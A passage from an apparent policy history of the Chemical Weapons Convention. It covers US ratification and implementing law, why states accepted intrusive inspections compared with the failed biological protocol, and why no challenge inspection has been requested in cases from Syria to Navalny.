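The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Its resolution attached 28 conditions. One required that, if the owner refused consent, inspectors have a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection and an administrative warrant for a routine one. Another required the President to certify that the treaty did not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls.

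The Senate also barred any sample collected in the United States from being sent to a foreign laboratory. This dealt with part of Bailey's objection, but it took away a right that inspectors have under the treaty. Inspectors normally analyse samples on site, but in rare cases they might need to send one away, such as when a government has cleaned its equipment or used it to make a similar commercial chemical. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, on-site analysis could be inconclusive if a plant made sarin and then ran the pesticide methyl-parathion through the same reactors. Inspectors could still use a laboratory in the United States, but other governments would then have to trust a laboratory in the country under suspicion.

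### The law of 1998 and the President's veto

The treaty binds governments, so Congress still had to pass a law requiring companies to report and admit inspectors. Both houses passed versions in 1997, but the Senate did not vote on a House addition before Congress went into recess, and the bill died. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (1998), the arms control analyst Amy Smithson criticised the delay, writing that the United States was not fully complying with the treaty and that its chemical companies had no guidelines for their declarations. Congress passed the law in October 1998 as part of Public Law 105-277, which *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2003) lists as the implementing legislation.

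The law includes the Senate's rules on warrants and its ban on sending samples abroad. It also lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Opponents had complained that the United States could not stop a challenge inspection without the votes of other governments, and this power allows it to do so.

Smithson argued that this power directly contradicts the duty to accept challenge inspections anywhere on American territory. The treaty's text supports her, because it deals with national security through managed access, which still requires a government to admit the inspectors. As Asada reads it, the constitutional clause would not justify a presidential refusal either. The clause protects a government that cannot get a warrant in time, but the Constitution would not require a President to turn inspectors away on security grounds.

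According to Smithson, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules as written. These organisations had the most to hide, and Congress did not need the exemptions to win them over. The objections came from members of Congress who thought the protections in those rules were too weak.

Before the law passed, Smithson predicted that other countries would use the American exemptions as an excuse to refuse challenge inspections or keep samples from leaving their territory. Her prediction is not evidence that any country has copied the exemptions, and no President has yet had occasion to refuse a challenge inspection. But if the United States ever requests one, the accused government could point out that American law allows the President to refuse such a request.

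## Which conditions made acceptance possible?

Governments made two decisions when they joined the Convention. They gave up chemical weapons, and they agreed to let inspectors into any site on their territory. Six conditions might explain why:

- chemical weapons had lost much of their military value
- the Cold War ended
- Iraq's weapons alarmed other governments
- a taboo already surrounded poison gas
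- the treaty bound all its members equally
- governments found ways to shield unrelated secrets from inspectors.

Several of these conditions help explain why governments gave up chemical weapons but not why they admitted inspectors. The best available comparison is with biological weapons. Many of the same governments spent the late 1990s negotiating a similar inspection plan for biological weapons, and the United States rejected it in July 2001. A condition that held for both kinds of weapon cannot on its own explain why only the chemical plan succeeded.

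### Falling military value

On 13 May 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that once the treaty took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation. He also committed the country to destroying its whole stockpile within ten years of that date (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). The United States had previously wanted to keep a small reserve in case a country outside the treaty attacked with gas. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, published that week, reported that many people saw the change as a lesson of the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had just used conventional weapons to defeat an army that owned poison gas.

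The United States was also giving up less than the promise suggests. Congress had already told the Army to destroy its old chemical weapons, and the Army planned to finish by 1999. In June 1990, before there was any worldwide treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons within ten years, though they had still not settled how to inspect each other's destruction work when GAO reviewed the accord in September 1991.

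Other evidence suggests that chemical weapons were still useful. In *The "Moral High Ground" of Chemical Weapons Has Been A Loser* (1986), the Association of the United States Army, a private group that supports the Army, called for new binary weapons to replace the aging stockpile. It argued that the United States lagged further behind the Soviet Union in chemical warfare than in any other field, and that a freeze on American production since 1969 had achieved nothing. New weapons, it said, would deter a Soviet gas attack and give Moscow a reason to negotiate.

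Moscow accepted challenge inspections the next year, as the association might have hoped, although Soviet policy on inspections was also changing in the missile talks. The association wanted gas mainly to deter Soviet gas and to bargain it away. Weapons kept for those purposes lose most of their value once the other side gives up its own, provided somebody can check that it has.

During the 1980s Iraq attacked Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population with chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that well-equipped soldiers could protect themselves with detectors, masks and suits, which somewhat reduced their ability to fight, but that gas could still devastate civilians and poorly equipped armies. Other governments seem to have noticed how effective it could be. According to GAO, the number of countries with confirmed chemical warfare programmes rose from about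 five in 1984 to more than 20 in 1991.

That March, the US Navy's intelligence chief named 14 countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact that probably had chemical weapons. Ten of them have since joined the Convention, including China, India, Iran and Pakistan. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not, nor has Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations. GAO reported that some countries were expected to stay out as long as their neighbours had nuclear weapons. A government in that position might still want chemical weapons as a deterrent.

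Chemical weapons had therefore lost value mainly for countries with other powerful weapons. That made it easier for the two largest owners to give them up, but it does not explain the inspections. In 1972 governments banned biological weapons without any inspections, partly because armies thought the weapons' effects on a battlefield were too unpredictable. Bernauer records that some governments, notably the American and British, refused to ban chemical weapons in the same way. One reason they gave was that chemical weapons were more useful in war. A government has little reason to search a rival's bases for a weapon that neither side wants. Governments apparently insisted on inspections because chemical weapons were still useful, though not useful enough for the superpowers to insist on keeping them.

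### The end of the Cold War

The dates only partly fit the explanation that the end of the Cold War made acceptance possible. The United States proposed inspections without a right of refusal in 1984, when relations with Moscow were poor. The Soviet Union accepted them in August 1987, more than two years before the Berlin Wall fell. Only the final settlement, in 1992, came after the Soviet Union collapsed.

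Relations had improved by 1987, so a thaw may have made inspections easier to accept before the Cold War formally ended. Some evidence about Soviet thinking comes from the missile talks of the same period. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, draw on memoirs and Politburo records to argue that Soviet leaders came to see inspections as less of a threat to sovereignty. The leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that visits might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly affect the balance of power. On this account, they could accept inspections without trusting Washington more, though their trust may also have grown.

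The Cold War explanation fits American behaviour less well. As the rivalry faded in 1990 and 1991, the United States became more worried about inspectors and pushed for longer delays and less access. The end of the Cold War may even have weakened the demand for strict treaties. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a paper from CISSM at the University of Maryland, recounts that in the 1990s many former advocates of binding arms control turned to informal projects and voluntary openness, which they thought would reduce nuclear dangers faster.

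Treaty counts suggest that the 1990s were unusual. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, nearly 40 per cent of which had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Wan, Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that this opportunity has closed.

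Their figures fit other explanations as well. After 17 agreements in a decade, governments may have had fewer easy subjects left. The categories also seem loose, since the article lists the SALT agreements of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, although they relied on each side's own satellites. Not everyone agrees that treaties need good relations. Egel and Vaynman, writing in War on the Rocks in 2021, looked beyond American-Russian cases and found that governments had reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

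Better relations as the Cold War ended probably helped negotiators finish the Convention. But they were not enough to bring inspections to biological weapons, and the United States rejected a plan for such inspections about ten years later.

### Alarm after Iraq

President Bush opened his statement of May 1991 with the Gulf War, which he said had "once again raised the specter of chemical weapons". He wanted a treaty within about a year, so he asked for a target date and suggested that the negotiators stay in continuous session until they finished. The Conference on Disarmament adopted the text less than 16 months later, after more than two decades of talks.

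Governments were already alarmed about chemical weapons before the Gulf War. In 1984, after Iraq used gas against Iran, a group of mostly Western countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls on chemicals. Large shipments still got through. In 1988 American customs officers seized 118 tons of an ingredient for mustard agent on its way to Iran, but six earlier shipments totalling 635 tons had already reached Iran and Iraq. By May 1991 the group's members had agreed to control all 50 chemicals on their list, wherever the buyer was.

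Export controls restrict what other countries can buy. A government frightened by Iraq could support them without opening any of its own bases to inspectors, so its support was weak evidence that it would accept limits on itself. Unlike export controls, the treaty would oblige countries like Iraq to disarm if they joined. In return, the government would have to accept the same rules.

The war was also less clear evidence than it seemed that conventional weapons could deter a gas attack. Iraq had not used its gas against the coalition, but nobody knew why. Admiral David Jeremiah, the second-ranking American officer, thought the Iraqis might have kept it in central stores deep inside the country and run out of time to distribute it.

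Alarm about biological weapons was at least as strong, but it did not lead to inspections. In September 1991 Ronald Lehman, the head of the US arms control agency, told a conference in Geneva that Iraq had clearly run a biological weapons programme despite signing the treaty against them, and he accused the Soviet Union of having an extensive one. But he said the United States knew of no way to make the biological ban effectively verifiable (Newmann 1991, *US Proposes Strengthening Weapons Convention*). Four months earlier, Bush had called for a chemical treaty with effective inspections. Fear of Iraq probably sped up the chemical talks and may explain the American concession on retaliation, but it came too late to explain why Moscow had accepted inspections in 1987.

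### The taboo against gas

Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, gives more weight to moral attitudes. In an interview for *Rules of Engagement*, from the American history programme BackStory, he argued that people grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The longer armies owned gas without using it, the more people believed that nobody should use it. Even governments that did use it strengthened the taboo by denying that they had.

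Price (2013) applied the same reasoning to Syria in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, arguing that the large gas attack there that year had strengthened the taboo. Both sides in the war denied responsibility, public outcry was widespread, and Syria joined the Convention.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against this argument. The taboo looks strong whether a government avoids gas or uses it and lies about it, but a government might lie simply because it fears sanctions or air strikes. Price was also writing in October 2013, before it became clear that Assad would keep using chemical weapons after joining the treaty. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* points out that the United States, Britain and France did not carry out the punitive strikes they had discussed, and that many of those involved in chemical attacks in Syria seemed unlikely to face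 trial soon. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* adds that somebody has used chemical weapons in almost every decade since their invention.

A taboo can survive violations, as the one against murder does, but the taboo against gas applied mainly to using it. The superpowers still kept tens of thousands of tons of gas for decades after the Geneva Protocol and planned how they might use it. The taboo may have made it embarrassing to defend a right to own such weapons in public, and it certainly influenced American chemical companies, which wanted no further association with them.

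The moral taboo against chemical weapons does not explain why states accepted inspections, because the same taboo covers biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of both in 1925, and governments banned possession of biological weapons two decades before banning possession of chemical ones. According to the US government's commentary on the Convention, the biological treaty committed its members to keep negotiating a chemical ban. If moral disgust were enough to open laboratories to foreign inspectors, biological inspections should have come first.

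### The same rules for everyone

Until 1991, the United States wanted to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons, which would have made the treaty unequal, at least for a time. American officials later admitted that the idea had been extremely unpopular in Geneva, where only the Soviet Union supported it. GAO listed the decision to drop it as removing one obstacle to a treaty. In 1994 the Heritage Foundation urged the Senate to demand a new chemical treaty, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would permanently let certain countries, including the United States, keep their weapons.

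A treaty that let some states keep their chemical weapons would probably have attracted fewer members. Developing countries were already suspicious of challenge inspections, and they would have had to accept them from governments that still had these weapons. GAO's report suggests that some governments also thought it unequal to give up chemical weapons while a neighbour kept nuclear ones, and objected to doing so.

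Many states have accepted inspections on unequal terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire them and opened their civilian nuclear plants to inspectors. Some agreed under pressure from the superpowers, and some won concessions in return. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. It also saw an advantage, because inspectors could assure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

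Biological weapons show that equal rules are not enough either. The biological treaty bans the weapons for all its members, and the inspection plan would have applied to all of them, but it would have burdened some more than others. The American negotiator complained in 2001 that his country had more secrets at risk than any other at the talks because it ran the largest declared biodefence programme.

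### Monitoring that reassures also exposes

By 1990 Britain had satisfied itself that it could let inspectors into nuclear weapons sites without revealing how the weapons worked. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why that mattered. Rivals rarely agree not to arm, even though doing so would save them both money and each could prove its compliance by letting the other look around. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspector who can see that a base holds no banned weapons may also see how to attack it.

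They model this with two states, one that might secretly arm and another that watches it. A deal has to meet what they call the transparency and security requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

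The transparency requirement can be written as an inequality. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the state that might arm will keep the deal if

(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *G* is what the state gains if it does, and *k* is what the programme costs. *S* is the benefit the deal creates, which the other side can offer as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating, and *d* is the chance that monitoring detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

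Suppose a secret programme costs 1, has a one in ten chance of success and would bring a gain of 65, while the deal is worth 10. The right side is then 5.5, and the two sides balance when *d* is 0.5, so inspectors need at least an even chance of catching the programme. If the state can allow inspections that effective without exposing anything dangerous, a deal is possible. If inspections with a 30 per cent chance of detection would already endanger its secrets, no level of inspection satisfies both governments, even though both would gain from a deal.

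Iraq after 1991 is a clear example of a state with security reasons to resist inspections. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the earlier programmes and also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest demands would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons.

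The two researchers also tested the theory on the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then found that it could not accept them itself. The final version gave inspectors much narrower access. At one factory, for example, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

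Coe and Vaynman's article does not cover the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty's history fits their theory well. Moscow and Washington each balked at the idea of inspectors in their most secret plants, and they settled on a text that let them cover equipment and restrict the analysis of samples. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an independent inspectorate can ease the problem if both sides trust it to report cheating and nothing else. The OPCW was designed to be such an inspectorate, but Iraq's experience with the CIA shows how easily that trust can fail.

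A weakness of the theory is that researchers usually judge how dangerous an inspection would have been from what officials said about it, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons may use secrecy as an excuse. The British trials are better evidence because they tested the danger directly, before governments had agreed on the final rules.

### Telling weapons from ordinary products

Vaynman developed the idea further with Tristan Volpe, a specialist in nuclear policy, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask why some technologies are easier to control than others when nearly all have civilian uses, and they score each technology on two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, and so how much else an inspector might learn by looking at it.

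| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships: agreements that states could check from outside |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons: no agreement |

A treaty needs intrusive inspections when military use of a technology is hard to recognise, but if the technology is also widespread, those inspections expose too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, but nuclear plants fall outside the dead zone because inspecting one reveals little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

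The study applied these measures to 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Most of the results fit its theory. The study takes other influences on arms control as given and does not claim that technology decides the outcome.

They give chemical technology and biological technology since 1953, the two cases that matter most here, the same scores: hard to distinguish, with low military and high civilian integration. Yet they place chemical technology with nuclear, where they expect inspections to be possible, and biological technology in the dead zone. The outcomes do differ in that way, but identical scores cannot explain why. The difference must come from something that a choice between "low" and "high" is too coarse to show, or from outside the theory.

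### Why the biological plan failed

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention worked on an inspection protocol for six and a half years. Their chairman, Tibor Toth, reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise, usually modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would have required governments to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government would not support the text even with changes. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the reasons at length.

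Mahley argued first that inspectors would not know which biological facilities to visit. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so making them requires recognisable equipment, and it is economical to do so in a limited number of plants. If inspectors found an undeclared plant of this kind, that alone would raise suspicion. By contrast, almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work. The United States had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Governments would declare an almost random selection, inspectors would visit a random sample of those, and most visits would be in the countries least likely to cheat.

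This contrast is real, but Mahley exaggerated it by saying that chemical inspectors visited every relevant plant regularly. At the rate planned for 2003, they would have needed decades to see each plant that made unscheduled chemicals. Biology did lack a short list of the most important places, like the small group of American plants that handled Schedule 2 chemicals.

Mahley also argued that inspectors would learn too little even if they went to the right place. His government had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that the results would still not be useful, accurate or complete. In 1991, Lehman had already called legitimate biological research "in many cases virtually indistinguishable" from weapons research. Inspectors at a chemical plant can look for missing tonnes by comparing what came in with what went out, but a similar audit would prove much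 less at a biological laboratory, which can grow a dangerous culture from a tiny sample.

If Mahley was right, an assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model does not hold for biological weapons. They assume that a state can always make detection likely enough by giving inspectors more access, and that only the risk to its secrets holds it back. For biological weapons, even full access might not have made detection likely enough.

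His third concern was that visits would expose secrets. A visitor might work out a company's production capacity, and from that its market and profits, or copy an efficient layout. If the company hid sensitive items from view, as the draft allowed, it might look guilty. The military risk was greater, because research on defending against germ weapons can closely resemble research on attacking with them. In the American view, a declaration detailed enough to reveal a hidden weapons programme would also have revealed what the United States could and could not defend against.

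The United States had raised many of the same objections to chemical inspections ten years earlier, when it worried about stealth aircraft, but then accepted a compromise. The difference in 2001 was that it expected almost nothing in return. Mahley said his government could not run such risks when it saw "no corresponding benefit" in slowing the spread of the weapons.

These reasons come from one government defending an unpopular decision, and other delegations disagreed with its assessment. Countries also had more ordinary disputes: some wanted to abolish export controls among members of the protocol, and at least one wanted to delete the references to confidential business information. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, partly blames these disputes but thinks the nature of the technology made them harder to settle. A new American administration had also taken office six months earlier.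 Mahley said the objections went back to the first sessions in 1995, but a different president might have kept negotiating.

### Necessary or merely helpful?

| Condition | Chemical treaty, 1992 | Biological protocol, 2001 | Nuclear treaty, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons had little military value | For the superpowers, but not for Iraq | Disputed | No |
| Cold War over | Yes, but main concessions came earlier | Yes | No |
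| Alarm about the weapons spreading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier treaty against their use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same rules for all members | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secrets could be shielded | Yes, after long dispute | No, according to the United States | Largely, because nuclear plants stand apart |
| Inspectors could find enough to be useful | Yes, for large-scale production | No, according to the United States | Yes |
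| **Inspections accepted** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes, by states without the weapons** |

Alarm, a taboo, equal rules and the end of the Cold War were not enough, even in combination, to produce inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Many states accepted nuclear inspectors without equal rules and in the middle of the Cold War. These conditions still seem to have helped. Equal rules may have been essential to the chemical treaty's nearly universal membership, since it is hard to imagine India or Iran joining a treaty that let the United States keep its chemical weapons.

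The ability to shield secrets is the condition most likely to have been necessary. It is the only one of the six original conditions that matches the outcome in all three cases, and the main holdouts in the chemical talks agreed only after the text protected their most sensitive sites. The comparison with biology adds a seventh condition, that inspectors must be able to find enough to justify the intrusion. Governments accepted a large loss of sovereignty when they expected to learn something about their rivals in exchange.

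Low military value was probably necessary in a narrower sense. A state that already owns a weapon seems to accept constraints on it only if it decides it can manage without the weapon. The five nuclear powers still valued their weapons and kept them, so the nuclear treaty did not require them to disarm in the way the chemical treaty required of its members. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that designing ways to verify a deal is worthwhile only once both sides are open to one in principle. Better inspection methods would not have persuaded a government determined to keep its chemical weapons.

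One successful treaty is weak evidence that these conditions mattered. All six conditions were present to some degree when governments agreed on the chemical treaty's text, so that case alone cannot show which were necessary. The two comparisons help, but three cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, and the cases are not independent. The biological negotiators copied the chemical treaty, and the United States strongly influenced all three outcomes. The entries for biology also rest heavily on what American officials said when explaining a refusal. If Washington had run trial inspections at its own biological laboratories and published the results, as Britain did for its nuclear weapons sites, those results would better show whether it could not protect its secrets or had decided not to try.

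## Have the inspections constrained states since 1997?

In July 2023, the Convention's members finished destroying all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared, with OPCW inspectors watching. That October, the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that this fulfilled one of the treaty's main goals.

The total counts only weapons that governments declared. In its May report on Syria, the OPCW (2026) said it had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities the country had declared. That same month, a team searching undeclared sites in Syria found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The negotiators had created challenge inspections to find undeclared weapons like these.

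### No requests in 28 years

Mathews recalls in Thakur and Haru's book that in 1992 some of those involved expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in the treaty's early years. The OPCW confirmed in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use since 1997. The disputes of 2026 over Russia and Sudan have gone through milder procedures.

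The inspectors cannot start a challenge inspection themselves. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General told the Council that nobody had made a "sufficiently substantiated request" for further action on Sudan, and that the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative.

Members have instead used procedures that depend more on cooperation.

| Procedure | Whose cooperation it needs | Examples |
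|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The accused state writes the answer | Russia in 2021 and 2026, Sudan |
| Technical assistance visit | The state that invites the experts | Britain, Germany, Ukraine |
| Special missions | The government that controls the sites | Syria |
| Challenge inspection | The accused state, which may not refuse | None |

Mathews notes that several governments have used the treaty's clarification procedures to resolve their concerns about others. These procedures let an honest government correct a mistake in its declaration without the embarrassment of an inspection. Cases are harder when the accused government has something to hide and controls the evidence.

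### Iran and Guantánamo Bay

At the treaty's 2003 review conference, the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. It also named Sudan as a concern, but it did not request an inspection of either country. Iran used its right of reply to deny the charge and to accuse the United States of breaking the treaty, partly through the law Congress had passed to implement it. According to Asada, such public accusations damage the credibility of challenge inspections when no request follows.

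The American statement, as Asada quotes it, listed types of chemical agent but no location. A challenge inspection needs a site, and the United States may have been confident about Iran's programme without knowing where to send inspectors. Or it may have known a location but not wanted to reveal it.

That difficulty does not arise at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which Cuba could ask the OPCW to inspect. A 1903 agreement gives the United States "complete jurisdiction and control" of the area and leaves Cuba "ultimate sovereignty". Asada uses the base to illustrate a legal question and describes no actual accusation by Cuba.

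Despite its hostile relations with the United States, Cuba has never made such a request. It knows where the base is and has little American goodwill to lose, but it may not believe that the base contains chemical weapons, or it may fear that the United States would demand an inspection in return.

### Syria after Douma

On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine onto a residential building in the rebel-held town of Douma. The gas killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to Greengarden's law journal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

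Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection first. He quotes Paul Walker, an arms control specialist at the environmental group Green Cross International, asking why the United States had not requested one if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them.

One of the sites, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, shows what inspectors might have faced. In November 2016 the Executive Council had ordered twice-yearly inspections there, with unrestricted access to every building and room. On paper, this gave inspectors more freedom than a challenge inspection, where the host can use managed access.

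Syria learned on 19 January 2017 that inspectors planned to arrive ten days later. It asked for a postponement because of security concerns and let them in on 25 February, 37 days after the first notice. The inspectors did not inspect every area. The OPCW reported that two inspections of Barzah before the missile strike, the second in November 2017, had found no scheduled chemicals in the samples and no activity that broke the treaty.

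The clean results did not prove much. Chlorine is not a scheduled chemical, and Greengarden points out that Syria could have moved any cylinders while it kept the inspectors waiting. A challenge inspection would have had stricter deadlines, which could have cut the wait to several days. But the Syrian government would still have controlled the roads, the buildings and the inspectors' safety, and it had already failed to give the full access the Council had ordered.

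The US Defense Department acknowledged that the missiles, too, had probably left Syria with some ability to carry out chemical attacks. A year earlier, the United States had struck the Shayrat air base after a sarin attack killed more than 80 people, and Syrian aircraft were taking off from the base again within hours.

Members also relied on special teams in Syria. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains that the teams' investigations rested on the Director-General's general authority to uphold the treaty, which the Council confirmed. A Fact-Finding Mission establishes what happened in reported attacks. In June 2018, two months after the Douma attack, the Conference told the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators too, and an Investigation and Identification Team took on that work.

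The identification team has named perpetrators, but slowly. In its fifth report, published in January 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder near Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The attack injured 35 people. The finding came more than nine years after the attack, when the government responsible had already fallen. The OPCW credited the new authorities with providing access and documents.

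Evidence can disappear even under a cooperative government. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from Syria's old government told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat advised the new authorities to keep the cylinders where they were, and both sides postponed the inspectors' visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that may have come from them. By March 2026, Syria and the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 problems that inspectors had identified in the country's declaration since 2014.

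The special teams probably produced more evidence than a single challenge inspection would have, because they could return for years and interview witnesses, but they did not stop the attacks. Greengarden cites researchers who counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government, though some of the attacks took place before Syria joined the treaty.

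### Russia and the poisonings

In 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent living in Salisbury, England. Another Novichok poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. FDD's *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), a paper from a Washington research institute that favours tougher action against Russia, notes that the OPCW confirmed a Novichok-class agent in both cases.

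Britain and Germany wanted the OPCW's help and could give it samples. Russia could have given it access to witnesses and records in Russia, but the two could not agree on terms for a technical assistance mission. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported that some had hoped the mission would help resolve the dispute.

In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries, most of them Western, tried the clarification procedure (Meier and Kelle 2021). Russia replied two days before the deadline. Its response included its own questions for France, Germany, Sweden, Britain and the OPCW, and more than 230 pages of mostly official correspondence, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. The 45 governments repeated their request, and Russia again reacted with irritation.

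Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. Their *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) concluded that poisoning was highly likely the cause of his death. Russia called the accusations "absurd insinuations" and argued that epibatidine fell outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

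The legal argument is weak. The treaty's definition covers any toxic chemical that someone uses to kill, and the Director-General wrote to the five governments on 2 March 2026 that it made no difference whether the poison came from an animal or a laboratory.

The FDD paper urged OPCW members to press for an investigation inside Russia, including inspections of suspected weapons facilities. The five governments instead requested clarification again on 5 March, this time through the Executive Council. Russia replied eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows that France wrote again on 4 May and that the Council's chairperson circulated the letter to members before their July session.

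Germany (2026) told the Council in March that Navalny's death revealed a second undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme, in addition to Novichok, and that it was therefore asking Russia for answers. A government that is confident another member has two illegal programmes has about as strong a reason as any to request a challenge inspection.

Still, it is hard to see which site Germany would have named. Poisoning one person takes very little material, and a small laboratory could have made it years earlier. The prison was the one obvious location, but inspectors would have arrived two years after the death.

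### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine says Russia has broken the Convention more than 10,000 times since the invasion of 2022, and the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the executive council of the OPCW* repeats that figure. Germany has accused Russia of routinely using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent, as a method of warfare. Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine.

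By March 2026 the OPCW had made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine at the Ukrainian government's request. Its reports confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas. Since the treaty bans tear gas as a method of warfare, the reports support the claim that someone broke it, but they do not identify who.

Britain wants the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators under its existing powers. The Director-General replied that the 2018 decision created a system to do this only for Syria, and that members would have to approve one for any other country. In the meantime, the Secretariat can give technical help to Ukraine's own investigators. Britain's ambassador supported this without reservation (Rampling, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

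In July 2025 Russia asked for its own technical assistance visit. Eight months later the two sides were still discussing legal and technical details. The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in November 2026 that Moscow expected the experts to come in 2027.

A challenge inspection would be a poor way to investigate these attacks. Russia may legally own tear gas for its police, so inspectors who found it in a Russian depot would still need evidence from the front. The procedure for investigating alleged use would work better, but no member has requested that either.

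### Why governments do not ask

Asada gives four reasons for the lack of requests, mostly with the United States in mind. The first is that an inspection might clear a guilty state. The public may treat a failure to find a violation as proof that there was none, even though inspectors can miss one. It would then be harder for a government to justify imposing sanctions or using force on its own. Asada thought Washington would rather leave a state under suspicion than risk an inspection that made it look innocent.

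Barzah fits this explanation well. Greengarden cites the clean inspections there when he questions why the coalition targeted it, though he also explains why the inspectors might have missed something.

Asada's second reason is fear of retaliation. When the United States accused Iran in 2003, Iran made accusations in return, and Russia responded to the questions it was asked in 2021 with questions of its own. A state that faced a challenge inspection could likewise request one in return. This would be especially awkward for the United States, because American law lets the President refuse an inspection and the treaty does not allow refusal.

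A request might also reveal intelligence sources, because the accuser has to explain its suspicion, though it can withhold its most sensitive evidence. Concern about protecting sources does little to explain why states held back over Navalny, because the five governments had already announced what their laboratories found.

Finally, a government may not want to damage its relations with the accused state. This could explain silence about a friendly country or a useful trading partner, but it is less convincing for Germany and Russia in 2026, because Germany had already publicly accused Russia of running two illegal weapons programmes.

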